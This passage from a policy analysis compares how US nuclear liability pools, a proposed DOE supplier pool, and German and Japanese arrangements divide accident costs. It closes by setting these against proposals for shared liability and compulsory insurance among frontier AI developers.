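Supporters of equal shares can argue that the pool doesn't need to punish careless owners because the NRC already does. The sums support this argument. If shares were proportional to risk, an owner who brought a reactor with ten times the ordinary risk back to normal would save $747,000 a year, according to the earlier calculations. If carelessness adds even a 1 in 100 chance each year of a shutdown as expensive as Davis-Besse's, it costs the owner an average of $6.4 million a year, more than eight times as much.

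A regulator also has advantages over an insurer. The NRC has inspectors at every plant each working day, and the law requires owners to give it complete and accurate information. The NRC can also close a dangerous plant before an accident, whereas an owner charged a higher premium can pay it and keep operating the plant.

However, the power to close a plant is so drastic that the NRC rarely uses it. In the 28 years up to 2004, it ordered only one operating plant, Peach Bottom, to shut down. Fear of a shutdown can also encourage an owner to hide a problem, as FirstEnergy did. By contrast, an insurer can raise a premium slightly on modest evidence, without having to prove that the plant is unsafe. It can also lower the premium to reward improvements that leave the plant in the same column of the action matrix.

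Risk-based premiums might not have helped at Davis-Besse. If the pool had based them on the NRC's grades, the plant would have paid the lowest rate, because its grades were all green. To charge more, an insurer would have needed engineers who recognised what the acid and rust meant, or a formula that raised the premium as the leak rate rose, even within the legal limit. Davis-Besse is good evidence that a regulator can fail, but not that insurers would have done better with the same information.

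The recent cuts strengthen the case for risk-based premiums but also make them harder to set. ANI considers a plant's regulatory performance when it prices the primary layer, and a pool doing the same would have fewer inspection findings to use. It could hire its own inspectors, but would have to pay for work the NRC used to do.

Strict regulation is therefore a good reason to keep differences in premiums small, but not to eliminate them. Reactor owners are already regulated and also pay risk-based premiums in the primary layer and at NEIL, and the two seem to work together well enough. The argument for relying on regulation alone is even weaker for frontier AI developers, because they have no comparable regulator.

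## Small, modular and closed reactors

The NRC can't charge a badly run reactor more than a well-run one, but a reactor that is small enough or permanently closed can stay out of the secondary layer. US law accounts for differences in design by defining which reactors belong to the pool, then charging them all the same amount. A one-megawatt difference in capacity can therefore determine whether an owner owes a full share or nothing.

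### The size limits

Under the statute, as reproduced by OpenJurist, the owner of a reactor that generates less than 100 megawatts of electricity owes nothing to the secondary layer. Units of 100 to 300 megawatts on one site count as a single reactor if their combined capacity is no more than 1,300 megawatts. The owner of any other reactor of 100 megawatts or more owes a full share, regardless of the reactor's size. US reactors ranged from 482 to 1,317 megawatts in 2011, according to NEI's *NRC Insurance and Liability Requirements for Small Reactors* (2011).

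Congress added the rule for units of 100 to 300 megawatts in 2005, with small modular reactors in mind. Companies hope to make these in factories and install several on one site. Without the rule, each unit would owe a full share. According to the Congressional Research Service, a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would owe at most $165.9 million, including the surcharge, instead of $995.6 million. As of February 2025, nobody had built such a plant in the United States.

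### What four sites would owe

The table applies these rules to four sites after an accident that costs the pool's members the full $158 million per reactor, excluding the surcharge. The last column shows a flat charge per megawatt for comparison. The 94 reactors running in 2020 had a combined capacity of about 96,600 megawatts, according to the draft report that Hanson approved, so a charge of $154,000 per megawatt would raise as much from them as equal shares do.

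| Site | Total capacity | Shares owed | Charge | Charge per megawatt | Charge at a flat rate per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 1,100-megawatt reactor | 1,100 MW | 1 | $158 million | $144,000 | $169 million |
| Four of 300 megawatts | 1,200 MW | 1 | $158 million | $132,000 | $185 million |
| Twelve of 77 megawatts | 924 MW | 0 | $0 | $0 | $142 million |
| Two of 600 megawatts | 1,200 MW | 2 | $316 million | $263,000 | $185 million |

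Operators owe twice as much for the two 600-megawatt reactors as for the four 300-megawatt reactors, though both sites can generate the same amount of electricity. They owe nothing for the twelve 77-megawatt reactors, which together have 84 percent of the single large reactor's capacity. No obvious measure of danger would produce this pattern. Premiums based on total capacity would be fairly similar across the four sites, and premiums based on the number of reactors would be highest at the twelve-reactor site.

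The charge also jumps at each limit.

| Change in design | Charge before | Charge after |
|---|---|---|
| One reactor grows from 99 to 100 megawatts | $0 | $158 million |
| Thirteen reactors grow from 99 to 100 megawatts each | $0 | $158 million |
| Four reactors grow from 300 to 301 megawatts each | $158 million | $632 million |

The Act is less clear about a site whose total capacity exceeds 1,300 megawatts. NEI describes each qualifying combination as one reactor, so the owner of five 300-megawatt units could probably count four of them as one reactor and pay a second share for the fifth.

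A company planning a reactor near one of these limits has a reason to make it slightly smaller. The name of at least one design, GE-Hitachi's BWRX-300, suggests a size right at the limit. The choice of size may have had nothing to do with insurance, because 300 megawatts is also a common upper limit for calling a reactor small.

The modular rule helps only owners who build several units. The owner of a single 125-megawatt reactor owes as much as the owner of a 1,000-megawatt one, which NEI called an inequity. That is eight times as much per megawatt. At the electricity price assumed earlier, the smaller reactor would bring in about $39 million a year in sales if it ran 90 percent of the time. The yearly instalment of $24.7 million would take 63 percent of that, compared with 8 percent of the larger reactor's sales. If the owner had no other reactor, it couldn't get hardship relief either.

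### Many small reactors on one site

In a December 2011 paper, SECY-11-0178, the NRC's staff raised a concern about plants made up of many reactors below 100 megawatts. According to the NRC's *Resolved Policy Issues*, a list of questions about new designs that the agency considers closed, the staff saw a potential inequity because such a plant could generate as much electricity as a large reactor without joining the secondary layer. They also asked whether the insurance and government indemnity would be enough to pay all the public's claims.

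NuScale's small reactor is the usual example. The Congressional Research Service (2018) described a NuScale plant with 12 reactors, which one policy of at most $74 million would have covered. The 2025 version has up to six reactors of 77 megawatts, all in a single pool of water. An earthquake might damage several of them at once. In the memorandum *United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2021 Report to Congress*, the agency's senior staff official, Doane (2021), wrote that the lower insurance requirement could be a problem if such events made the off-site risk significantly higher than that from one unit.

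In 1975 Congress set out to end government indemnity for large reactors, but the government still provides it for plants like this. If the owner carries $74 million of insurance, the government covers the next $486 million, up to the liability limit of $560 million. The limit for a large reactor is about 29 times as high.

The licensees' estimates for a severe accident, $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion, allow a rough check. If they apply to a 1,100-megawatt reactor and damage rises in proportion to capacity, an accident at one 77-megawatt unit would cost between $420 million and $4 billion, and an accident at all twelve between $5.1 billion and $48 billion. The $560 million would be enough for one unit at the low end of the range, but far too little for twelve. Real small reactors might do much less damage, since their designers expect them to be safer than scaled-down current plants.

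The owner of a twelve-unit plant would pay about $83,000 a year for the indemnity under the old fee based on thermal capacity, if thermal capacity is three times electrical capacity. At the odds used earlier, the secondary layer happens to cost a large reactor's owner the same amount on average. With the indemnity, taxpayers would bear the risk instead of other reactor owners.

### A formula based on power and population

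The NRC does take hazard into account when it decides how much insurance the owner of a small reactor must buy. If the reactor produces more than 10 megawatts of heat but less than 100 megawatts of electricity, the required cover *F* is

*F* = *B* × *P*

The base amount *B* depends on the reactor's thermal power, and *P* is a factor for the population nearby. NEI's worked examples imply a *B* of about $185 per kilowatt of thermal power. For *P*, the NRC weights people roughly by the inverse square of their distance from the reactor, according to the draft that Hanson approved. Someone who lives one mile away counts about as much as four people two miles away, or 100 people ten miles away. The required cover is at least $4.5 million and at most $74 million. For still smaller reactors, the American Nuclear Society gives a range of $1 million to $2.5 million.

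One of NEI's examples is a 45-megawatt reactor with a thermal power of 135 megawatts. Its *B* is about $25 million, so with a population factor of 2 its owner must buy $50 million of cover. At a more remote site with a factor of 1, $25 million would be enough. For a 77-megawatt unit, *B* would be about $43 million, and the $74 million ceiling would apply once the population factor passed 1.7.

Under the formula, the owner of several small reactors on one site needs only as much cover as the reactor with the highest requirement. NEI therefore gives the same $50 million requirement for one 45-megawatt reactor, for 12 and for 24, although 24 of them could generate 1,080 megawatts. This large gap was part of what worried the NRC's staff in 2011.

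A reactor that made only heat, for example for a chemical plant, would also come under this formula, whatever its size, because the Act measures size in electrical megawatts. Its owner would need at most $74 million of cover and would owe nothing to the secondary layer. In 2011 NEI knew of no company actively pursuing such a reactor for the first round of licence applications, and in 2021 the NRC saw no need to change the Act's wording.

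Despite these gaps, the formula is good evidence that the NRC could weight the secondary layer by hazard. It relies on thermal power and population, which owners would have little room to dispute. Suppose all 95 reactors had the same thermal power, but half of them had twice the population factor of the rest. After the $10 billion accident described earlier, owners would owe about $133 million for each reactor with the higher factor and $67 million for each of the others, instead of $100 million each. Neither amount would reach the present cap. However, the formula sets the size of a policy, not an owner's share of a common bill, and far less money depends on it than would depend on those shares. It also gives no credit for running a plant well.

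The NRC has adopted a sliding scale for another charge, its annual fee. The fee is the same for every large reactor, but under a 2016 rule it varies with thermal capacity for small modular reactors. In 2023 the agency extended this rule to designs that use coolants other than ordinary water, and added a lower minimum fee and a separate rate for the smallest reactors.

### Leaving the pool after closure

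Once workers have removed the fuel from a closed reactor, its core can no longer melt. The main remaining danger is the used fuel, which needs cooling for years but gives off less heat over time. Neither the Act nor the NRC's regulations distinguish closed reactors from running ones, so a closed reactor stays in the retrospective premium pool until its owner obtains an exemption. The NRC has granted exemptions case by case, letting owners reduce their coverage as decommissioning progresses.

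In May 2018 the agency's staff sent the commissioners a draft rule to replace the exemptions. Under the draft, once a closed reactor met certain criteria, its owner could reduce the primary cover to $100 million and withdraw from the secondary layer without asking permission. The commissioners were still considering the draft in 2021.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't say why San Onofre 1 still participates in the secondary layer. The simplest explanation is that its owner never obtained an exemption. The owner owes the same as any other member, although the reactor adds almost nothing to the pool's expected losses, which makes it the clearest case of a member paying for risks it doesn't create.

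Exemptions end this kind of cross-subsidy but leave less money for victims. In October 2020, owners were decommissioning 25 US reactors. If all of them were in the pool today, it could raise up to $4 billion more after an accident. The effect of a closure also depends on what replaces the reactor. If a company replaced a 1,100-megawatt reactor with four 300-megawatt units, the pool would stay the same size. Two 600-megawatt reactors would make it one share larger, and twelve 77-megawatt units would make it one share smaller.

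Even for stored fuel, the insurance rules depend more on the type of licence than on the danger. Owners often keep used fuel in dry casks after dismantling the reactor, and they must continue to insure it if they hold a reactor licence. The NRC's regulations don't require liability insurance for a separate storage site with its own type of licence, although the agency's staff see "little technical difference" between the two kinds of storage. Applicants for such sites have promised to buy cover where they can get it.

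### Reopened plants and new licensing rules

The owner of Palisades, the reopened plant in Michigan, has presumably gone from owing nothing to the secondary layer to owing a full share. A reactor that restarts after years of standing idle might be riskier than average at first, or safer if the owner has replaced worn equipment, but the charge is the same either way.

The NRC is rewriting its licensing rules, and the new rules may also cover insurance. At a meeting about a planned licensing route, its staff listed financial insurance among the subjects the route would cover. They also proposed a limit on radiation doses as one condition for using the route. A similar test for insurance would sort reactors by the harm they could do to people nearby, which makes more sense than sorting them by megawatts.

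But without Congress, the NRC can expand the pool's membership but not shrink it. The Act lets it require the owner of a small reactor to buy the maximum private insurance, and any owner with that obligation must also join the secondary layer. The NRC therefore appears able to bring in reactors below 100 megawatts, but it couldn't use the same provision to release a running 125-megawatt reactor or give its owner a discount.

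Extending retrospective premiums to the smallest reactors could create a new anomaly. The rule for modular reactors counts several units as one facility only if each is between 100 and 300 megawatts, so twelve 77-megawatt reactors might owe twelve full shares, or $1.9 billion, unless the NRC found a way to treat them as one facility.

### Proposals for safer designs

Supporters of small reactors argue that equal shares would make the owners of these reactors pay for the dangers of older plants. The American Nuclear Society commissioned a study in 2010 that found the insurance requirements were too high for small modular reactors and took effect too early. The study concluded that owners of advanced small reactors should owe nothing for accidents at large plants, according to a 2019 paper by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

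Nuclear Engineering International's *SMRs on the radar in the USA* describes what seem to be the same study's detailed proposals. One would extend the exemption from the secondary layer to every reactor below 300 megawatts. Another would replace each site's mandatory property insurance with either a common trust fund for small reactors or cleanup funding from a body such as INPO.

Extending the exemption would bring the problem of 2011 to larger plants. Any number of 299-megawatt reactors on one site could owe nothing to the secondary layer, and victims of an accident there would lose access to the pool's money. The proposal makes sense only if these designs are so safe that victims would never need that money.

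R Street makes roughly that argument. A small core has more surface area relative to its volume than a large one, so natural processes can cool it without electricity, and R Street calls these designs "essentially meltdown proof". It suggests basing insurance requirements on a technology's safety and efficiency, or giving small modular reactors a separate pool with lower rates. If a new reactor had a tenth of the average risk, an equal share would cost its owner about $75,000 a year more than the losses the reactor was expected to add to the pool. But the safety claims are based on design and analysis rather than a record of commercial operation in the US.

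A separate pool would also be small for a long time. Ten sites paying half the present charge could raise $790 million, about a twentieth of what the existing secondary layer can raise. But each owner would bear a tenth of the shared cost of its own accident, instead of about a ninety-fifth, so it would have a stronger reason to take care.

In 2011, NEI considered a milder reform, a sliding scale of premiums for reactors between 100 and 500 megawatts. This would have reduced the jump at 100 megawatts and helped the owner of a single 125-megawatt unit. NEI recommended no change because it thought the existing rules were flexible enough and did not seriously obstruct small reactors. It also weighed the effect of any change on existing reactors, whose owners might have had to make up for the discounts.

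### Why the NRC recommended no change

In its 2021 report to Congress, the NRC recommended no changes to the Act for small or advanced reactors. Many designs were at an early stage, and the agency expected to learn more about accidents involving several units as it reviewed licence applications. At a public meeting in December 2020, designers and industry groups had also told it that no immediate action was needed because advanced reactors posed lower risks. Doane added that the NRC could correct the rules itself if they proved inequitable. The agency then closed the question its staff had raised in 2011.

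Waiting was reasonable when nobody had built one of these plants. The industry's answer is weaker evidence, because designers of reactors below 100 megawatts already had the exemption and could only lose from a review. Waiting for operating experience also has a drawback, because companies choose a reactor's size long before it runs, and a later change would burden owners who had planned around the old limits.

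The NRC wanted Congress to revisit the Price-Anderson Act fairly soon. According to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021), the agency recommended extending the Act for 10 years instead of the usual 20, mainly because companies were starting to deploy advanced reactors. Congress extended it by 40 years, to 2065. It can still amend the Act at any time, but it has no deadline for reconsidering the size limits until then.

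## Nuclear pools that do not split costs equally

In 2007 Congress ordered a second nuclear pool, for companies that supply foreign reactors, and wanted members' shares to reflect risk. Nearly 19 years later, the pool appears to have no final formula for setting those shares. Reactor owners in Germany and Japan have also divided accident costs unequally, mostly by size, and in both countries the company that has the accident pays more than the others.

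### The treaty behind the supplier pool

The supplier pool exists because of a treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, which governments adopted in 1997 and brought into effect in April 2015. After a serious accident in a member country, that country provides at least the first 300 million special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account) of compensation, which was about $462 million in mid-2014. If that isn't enough, the members contribute to an international fund.

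The treaty divides these contributions mainly by size. In 2014 dollars, a country owes $462 for each megawatt of its reactors' thermal capacity. The members then add a tenth of the resulting total and split it according to their United Nations assessment rates, which depend largely on national income. A country's contribution *K* is therefore

*K* = 462 × *M* + 0.1 × 462 × *T* × ( *u* / *U* )

Here *M* is the country's thermal capacity, *T* is the capacity of all members, *u* is the country's UN rate and *U* is the sum of the members' rates. The Federal Register (2014) calculates the US contribution using a thermal capacity of 307,000 megawatts. If all 30 countries that had reactors in 2014 joined, the US would owe $141.8 million for its capacity and $12.9 million for its UN rate, or about $155 million in total.

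The treaty also limits what one country can owe while membership is small. With six members, the US would have had about 68 percent of the capacity but owed only 30 percent of the fund, or $68.6 million. The calculation does not account for how safe a country's reactors are.

Under *42 USC 17373*, as published by OpenJurist, the Price-Anderson Act's funds cover the US contribution when the Act applies to the accident, as it does for accidents in the US. For most accidents abroad, suppliers must reimburse the government, because the treaty protects them from lawsuits that could otherwise expose them to unlimited liability. Congress wanted the suppliers' shares set "equitably, on the basis of risk".

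Congress didn't explain why it chose equal shares for one group and risk-based shares for the other. But it wrote that the new contribution should not upset "settled expectations" under the Price-Anderson Act, which may be why it left the reactor owners' charge alone. Suppliers also have no obvious unit on which to base equal charges. Some have sold whole power plants and others a few valves, so an equal charge per company would have been hard to defend.

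### What the law counts as risk

The law lists six factors for the Department of Energy to consider:

- what the supplier's goods and services are and what they are for
- how much the supplier sold to each foreign site
- the hazard if the goods or services fail
- the hazard of the site itself
- the legal, regulatory and financial system around the site
- the hazard of any transport involved

The department may exclude goods with negligible risk, goods not made specifically for nuclear sites, suppliers whose share would be tiny, and defunct companies with no successor. Suppliers have 60 days to pay after the department notifies them, or can pay in five yearly instalments with interest. If a company doesn't pay, the department can fine it up to twice its original bill.

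A supplier's safety record isn't one of the six factors, but the list only gives examples, so the department could have added it.

### Two formulas for a $150 million bill

In December 2014 the department proposed two formulas. The first uses the value of a supplier's exports and counts some goods double. Primary items, such as equipment that helps prevent or contain an accident, have a weight of 2. Secondary items, such as equipment for handling fuel or processing waste, have a weight of 1. Turbines and other ordinary power-plant equipment don't count. If *a* is the value of a supplier's primary sales, *b* is the value of its secondary sales and *S* is the weighted total for all suppliers, the supplier owes this share of the bill:

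*s* = ( 2*a* + *b* ) / *S*

In the department's example, a supplier has sold $4 million of primary items and $2 million of secondary ones, for a weighted total of $10 million. If the weighted total for all suppliers is $500 million, its share is 2 percent, and it owes $3 million of a $150 million bill.

The charge would probably be much smaller than in the example, where the supplier owes half as much as it has ever sold. Primary sales count from 1960, and the department's second formula defines a lead supplier as one with more than $500 million in sales by 2007, so a single lead supplier could exceed the example's total for the whole industry. If the weighted total were $20 billion (an assumed figure), the supplier in the example would owe $75,000.

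The second formula first divides the bill among four parts of the industry, using fixed percentages.

| Part of the industry | Fixed share | Part of a $150 million bill | How suppliers divide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole facilities, sold by lead suppliers from 1960 to 2007 | 50% | $75 million | Number of facilities |
| Equipment and technology | 25% | $37.5 million | Value of sales |
| Nuclear material and its transport | 15% | $22.5 million | Quantity |
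| Services | 10% | $15 million | Value of sales |

The department counts sales to reactors and reprocessing plants double because it considers accidents more likely there than at other nuclear sites. If lead suppliers had exported 25 reactors and nothing else, each reactor would add $3 million to its seller's bill. A company that had sold ten would owe $30 million, regardless of the reactors' designs. For whole power plants, the department's "risk-informed" formula therefore comes close to the US practice of counting reactors.

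Neither formula includes how strict the regulator is in the country receiving the goods, although the law lists this as a factor. A supplier with a history of faulty parts also would not pay more than a careful one. The department proposed using the NRC's rule on reporting defects only to decide which suppliers belong in the pool. A supplier would have to take part if that rule would apply to its goods in the US and the supplier held the export licence or authorisation.

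### How a cap shifts the bill

Every company that commented on the department's first inquiry in 2010 wanted a cap on what one supplier could owe. The department suggested a cap of $25 million, 5 percent of the bill, or 25 percent of the bill. Because the law requires suppliers to repay the whole US contribution, a cap for one company raises the charge for others.

Suppose one supplier has 20 percent of the weighted sales and would owe $30 million of a $150 million bill. A $25 million cap would save it $5 million and raise the other suppliers' bills by about 4 percent. A cap of 5 percent of the total bill would save it $22.5 million and raise the others' bills by about 19 percent, assuming none of them also reached the cap.

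A low cap can make the shares equal again. With 20 suppliers and a 5 percent cap, the pool could raise the full $150 million only if each company paid $7.5 million, however much it had sold. With fewer than 20 suppliers, the department would have to charge them all more than the cap.

### Why there is still no rule

The law required the department to set the formula by December 2010 and revise it every five years. The department asked for comments in July 2010 but didn't propose a rule until four years after the deadline. In August 2016 it proposed a form to collect export data from suppliers. The Department of Energy's *Section 934 Report* (2018) told Congress that the department would put the form on hold to reduce the burden on industry, and that it would look for the data elsewhere and issue a revised proposal.

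As of May 2025, the Department of Energy's web page for the rule listed no step after that report. The law still requires a rule. The section was in the April 2026 text of the US Code on PolicyRisk, a site that republishes federal law.

About 15 companies and industry groups commented on the 2014 proposal, including the Contractors International Group on Nuclear Liability (2015), an informal group of major US suppliers. According to the Department of Energy's summary, the industry supported the treaty but objected to much of the rule. Suppliers said they couldn't predict what they would owe, saw too little technical basis for the risk weights, and disliked having to report sales from before 2007. Some also objected to using the value of exports, because value isn't among the six factors, but many commenters wanted the formula to take export revenue into account.

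Some suppliers opposed the pool itself. They argued that it discouraged exports and that other treaty countries didn't charge their suppliers this way. They also wanted Congress to exempt them from paying for accidents at unusually risky foreign sites, which would have removed some of the risk that the formula was meant to reflect. The department rejected calls to change the law and insisted that it could write a fair rule.

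The technical objection is serious. The department chose the weights and percentages using its own knowledge of the industry and explained them without any calculation. Lowering the share for whole facilities from 50 to 40 percent would move $15 million of a $150 million bill from reactor vendors to other suppliers, and nothing in the proposal shows which figure is more accurate. Nuclear Engineering International (2015) partly blamed Congress, which it said had imposed "severe constraints" on how the department could divide the cost.

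But much of this dispute would have arisen under equal shares too. The department would still have had to decide who belonged to the pool, how far back to look and whether to cap the charge. Membership would have mattered even more, because a small parts maker would have owed as much as a company that sold entire reactors. Companies that thought the government should pay would have objected to any formula.

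The department also had little reason to hurry. The treaty didn't take effect until 2015, and no supplier owes anything until an accident abroad is large enough to require the fund. The law lets the department make companies provide the data it needs, so its lack of data after 2018 was partly its own choice.

The delay is weak evidence that risk weighting is impractical, especially for reactor owners. The department had to compare thousands of sales of very different goods, some more than 50 years old. A US reactor pool would have to compare fewer than 100 reactors, which ANI and the NRC already assess, and the same owners have accepted weighted calls at NEIL. The delay is stronger evidence that members of a new pool should agree on how to measure hazard before the pool starts.

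Leaving the formula unfinished also has a drawback, because the department would have to write it after an accident, when each supplier could calculate exactly what every version would cost it. Congress might have to provide the money in the meantime.

### Germany: the responsible company pays first

Germany's reactor owners avoided most of these arguments with a simpler measure. German law places no limit on an operator's liability, and since 2002 it has required €2.5 billion of financial cover for a large reactor. Insurance provided about €256 million of this. The operators' parent companies covered the rest through a mutual agreement, which they signed in 2001 and later extended.

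Under this agreement, the operator that had the accident would pay first, then its parent company. The other parents would contribute only if that wasn't enough, in shares roughly based on their nuclear capacity. In the early 2010s E.ON, the largest owner, had a share of 42 percent and RWE about 26 percent. If the agreement had to provide the full €2.24 billion above the insurance, those shares would come to about €940 million and €580 million.

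The agreement combined a charge based on size with one based on responsibility. It didn't adjust for a plant's operating record, and the responsible company paid first whether or not it had been careless. Still, a parent company with enough money would bear the whole loss above the insurance, compared with about 1 percent for the owner of a single US reactor.

The German arrangement protects victims less reliably than the US pool when the responsible company is weak. The other companies committed to cover losses only up to €2.5 billion, including the insurance, while the US pool can raise about $15 billion. Beyond €2.5 billion, victims would depend on what remained of the operator and its parent, or on the state.

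No accident ever required the companies to pay. Germany closed its last three power reactors in April 2023, so the agreement has lost most of its purpose, although closed plants still need some cover while they hold nuclear fuel. The agreement is good evidence that competitors can agree on unequal shares, but it doesn't show whether they would have paid those shares without disputing them.

### Japan: a pool that has collected money

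Japan's government set up its pool in 2011, after the Fukushima Daiichi accident, by creating a public body to help the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric, compensate the victims. The state provides the money first, and the nuclear companies repay it through yearly contributions.

All the companies pay a general contribution, and each company's share depends mainly on the size of its nuclear facilities. For much of the 2010s, the contributions totaled ¥163 billion a year, or about $1.5 billion at 2018 exchange rates. Tokyo Electric paid ¥56.7 billion of this, and Kansai Electric, the next largest, paid ¥31.5 billion.

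Those amounts are close to what an equal charge per reactor would have produced. Before the accident, Tokyo Electric had 17 of Japan's 54 power reactors and Kansai had 11, so they would have owed about ¥51 billion and about ¥33 billion of the ¥163 billion. Charging by size makes little difference when companies own similar reactors.

The larger difference comes from a special contribution that only Tokyo Electric pays. It was ¥110 billion in fiscal 2016 and ¥50 billion in fiscal 2018, when it raised Tokyo Electric's share of the total from about a third to half. The company responsible for the accident pays this contribution, but the amount depends on what it can afford while still supplying electricity, not on its degree of fault. The government approves the amount each year.

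The general contribution is more controversial because it makes other companies help pay for an accident that happened before the pool existed. Those companies can also pass the cost on to their customers. Since 2020 the government has collected part of the compensation cost through electricity grid charges, so people who buy power from companies without reactors pay too. Tokyo Electric can't add its special contribution to regulated electricity prices, so its owners are more likely to bear that cost.

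In 2023 the government raised its estimate of the compensation to ¥9.2 trillion, which would take more than 40 years to repay at the 2018 rate. But the companies have paid these contributions year after year, so the Japanese pool, unlike the US one, has been tested.

### One loss under five rules

Suppose four companies own 20 reactors with a total capacity of 20,000 megawatts. An accident at the company with four 500-megawatt reactors causes a $1 billion loss, which all four companies must share.

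The table applies each rule in simplified form. Under the German rule, the responsible company can pay $400 million before it runs out of money, and the others cover the rest in proportion to capacity. Under the Japanese rule, the responsible company pays a fifth of the bill as a special contribution, slightly less than Tokyo Electric's share in 2018, and all four companies then split the remainder in proportion to capacity. The supplier rule uses capacity instead of sales and doubles the weight for two companies whose reactors are near cities. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

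| Company's reactors | US reactor pool: equal shares | Capacity alone, as in most of the treaty's formula | German rule | Japanese rule | US supplier rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of 1,000 MW | 500 | 500 | 333 | 400 | 400 |
| Four of 1,250 MW | 200 | 250 | 167 | 200 | 200 |
| Four of 500 MW, near a city, where the accident happened | 200 | 100 | 400 | 280 | 160 |
| Two of 1,500 MW, near a city | 100 | 150 | 100 | 120 | 240 |

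The responsible company pays more than its equal share only under the German and Japanese rules. Under the supplier rule it pays less, even with a double weight, because its reactors are small. The company with two large reactors near a city loses the most under that rule. It would owe $240 million instead of $100 million for an accident it had no part in.

Charging by hazard and charging by responsibility can therefore have opposite effects on the same company. The German rule gives every owner a strong reason to prevent an accident at its own plant, as long as it has money to lose. None of these rules would charge a badly run plant more before it had an accident.

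## Proposals for a shared liability pool of AI developers

The most explicit plan for dividing the cost of an AI catastrophe among developers would charge riskier companies more. Its author modelled it on funds that protect bank depositors and insurance customers, not on the Price-Anderson Act. Writers who cite the Act mostly borrow its compulsory insurance, the nuclear industry's mutual insurer, or the idea of layered coverage. They say little about how developers would divide shared costs.

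Private insurance could not pay for an AI catastrophe today. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of coverage, and specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Hurricane Katrina, by comparison, did an estimated $125 billion of damage. State regulators have also approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

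### Charging riskier companies more

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a frontier developer causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, the other developers should pay the rest. Friedman is a law student who spent a summer at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group. Write *L* for the damage, *A* for what the responsible developer can pay, *w*(*i*) for the riskiness of another developer *i*, and *W* for the combined riskiness of all the others. Developer *i* would then owe

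*S*(*i*) = ( *L* − *A* ) × *w*(*i*) / *W*

Friedman suggests estimating a company's riskiness from its computing power, its revenue from AI and the number of parameters in its models (the values that training adjusts). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits, also charges banks by a formula that includes measures of risk. The rule that other developers pay only once the responsible company runs out of money comes from state guaranty funds, which make surviving insurers pay when another insurer fails. Friedman sets no upper limit on what the other developers could owe.

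These measures of riskiness mostly capture a company's size. Two developers with equally large models and equal revenue would owe the same, even if one tested its models thoroughly and the other hardly at all. Either could reduce its share only by doing less, for example by training smaller models. The formula therefore resembles the one for German reactor owners, whose shares followed capacity. Friedman also warns that a regulation with a fixed parameter threshold could soon miss dangerous models, because newer designs may do more with fewer parameters. A charge based on parameter counts would have the same problem. Test results or audit findings would be better inputs, if an independent party could supply them.

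The plan gives the responsible company a much stronger incentive than the nuclear pool does. Above the primary layer, the owner of a single US reactor pays about 1 percent of the damage from its own accident, whereas Friedman's developer would pay until it had nothing left. Friedman worries that bankruptcy might sometimes backfire, such as when the company was close to a safety breakthrough or a less careful rival bought its assets. The other developers could instead start paying once the damage exceeded a fixed sum or some fraction of the responsible company's means, or when an agency decided they should. Their payments could also be loans that the responsible company had to repay. Loans seem the best of these options, because they would keep the company in business and, if it recovered, make it bear the cost.

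Friedman expects developers who share the bill to monitor one another. They might agree on safety practices and outside audits, share tools for keeping AI systems under control, and set up a mutual insurer, as many large US law firms have done. An exemption from antitrust law would remove doubts about whether competitors may cooperate like this. Friedman also sees some benefit in any remaining moral hazard, since a company that fears a reckless rival has more reason to restrain it. But developers would need to see enough of each other's work to know who was reckless, and they have commercial reasons to keep that work secret. Reactor owners had shared liability for 20 months before Three Mile Island, and there was little sign that they monitored one another.

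### Compulsory insurance with a cap on liability

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) relies far more on nuclear history. Trout would make frontier developers liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law might define these by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the weapon involved or the infrastructure affected. Liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. It would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer. Liability would be capped, and developers would have to carry insurance.

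Trout wants the cap to be well above what a developer could pay by itself. He suggests that raising it far beyond about $200 billion, which is about twelve times the liability cap for a US reactor accident, would lead companies to scale back their activity rather than take more care. One of his reasons for compulsory insurance is that the most successful AI developers may be those that most underestimate the risks. This is a version of the winner's curse, the tendency for the highest bidder in an auction to be whoever most overestimates the prize. A premium would make these developers face a definite cost before anything went wrong.

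In the 2025 paper described earlier, Trout argues that the law should require a few frontier developers to carry about $2 billion or more of insurance for specific catastrophes. Policies could not exclude biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure, and developers could not meet the requirement with captives (subsidiaries that insure only their parent company). If the law instead required many companies to buy about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms, Trout expects that the largest developers would use captives and other insurers would wait for claims before trying to understand the risk.

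Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of this cover for 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit each year. ANI charges about 0.2 percent for a site with one reactor. Trout expects the market to fail to supply limits much above $500 million, and sees that as an opportunity for the government to encourage developers to form a mutual like NEIL. The government would threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers didn't. Trout prefers the mutual because it would return surpluses to its members, could borrow engineers from them, and would have more reason to invest in preventing losses.

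Even at the rates for smaller policies, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer between $120 million and $200 million a year, and it would pay only 1 percent of a $200 billion loss. The 2025 paper doesn't include a further layer of cover for larger losses, like the nuclear industry's, though a mutual could create one by charging its members after a loss, as NEIL can. Trout doesn't say how members would divide that charge.

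Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which provides insurance for AI systems. In a January 2026 article, Trout says that the research came before the job and that AIUC did not fund it. AIUC might still benefit from a law that created demand for people who can assess AI risks.

### A government fee based on expert surveys

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government indemnify developers for losses too large for any insurer to cover, and charge them a fee for each large training run. Trout criticises the fee that reactor owners paid for their government indemnity because it was based on a reactor's power, and so gave owners no reason to take more care once they had chosen the reactor's size. This criticism applies even more strongly to the equal retrospective premium.

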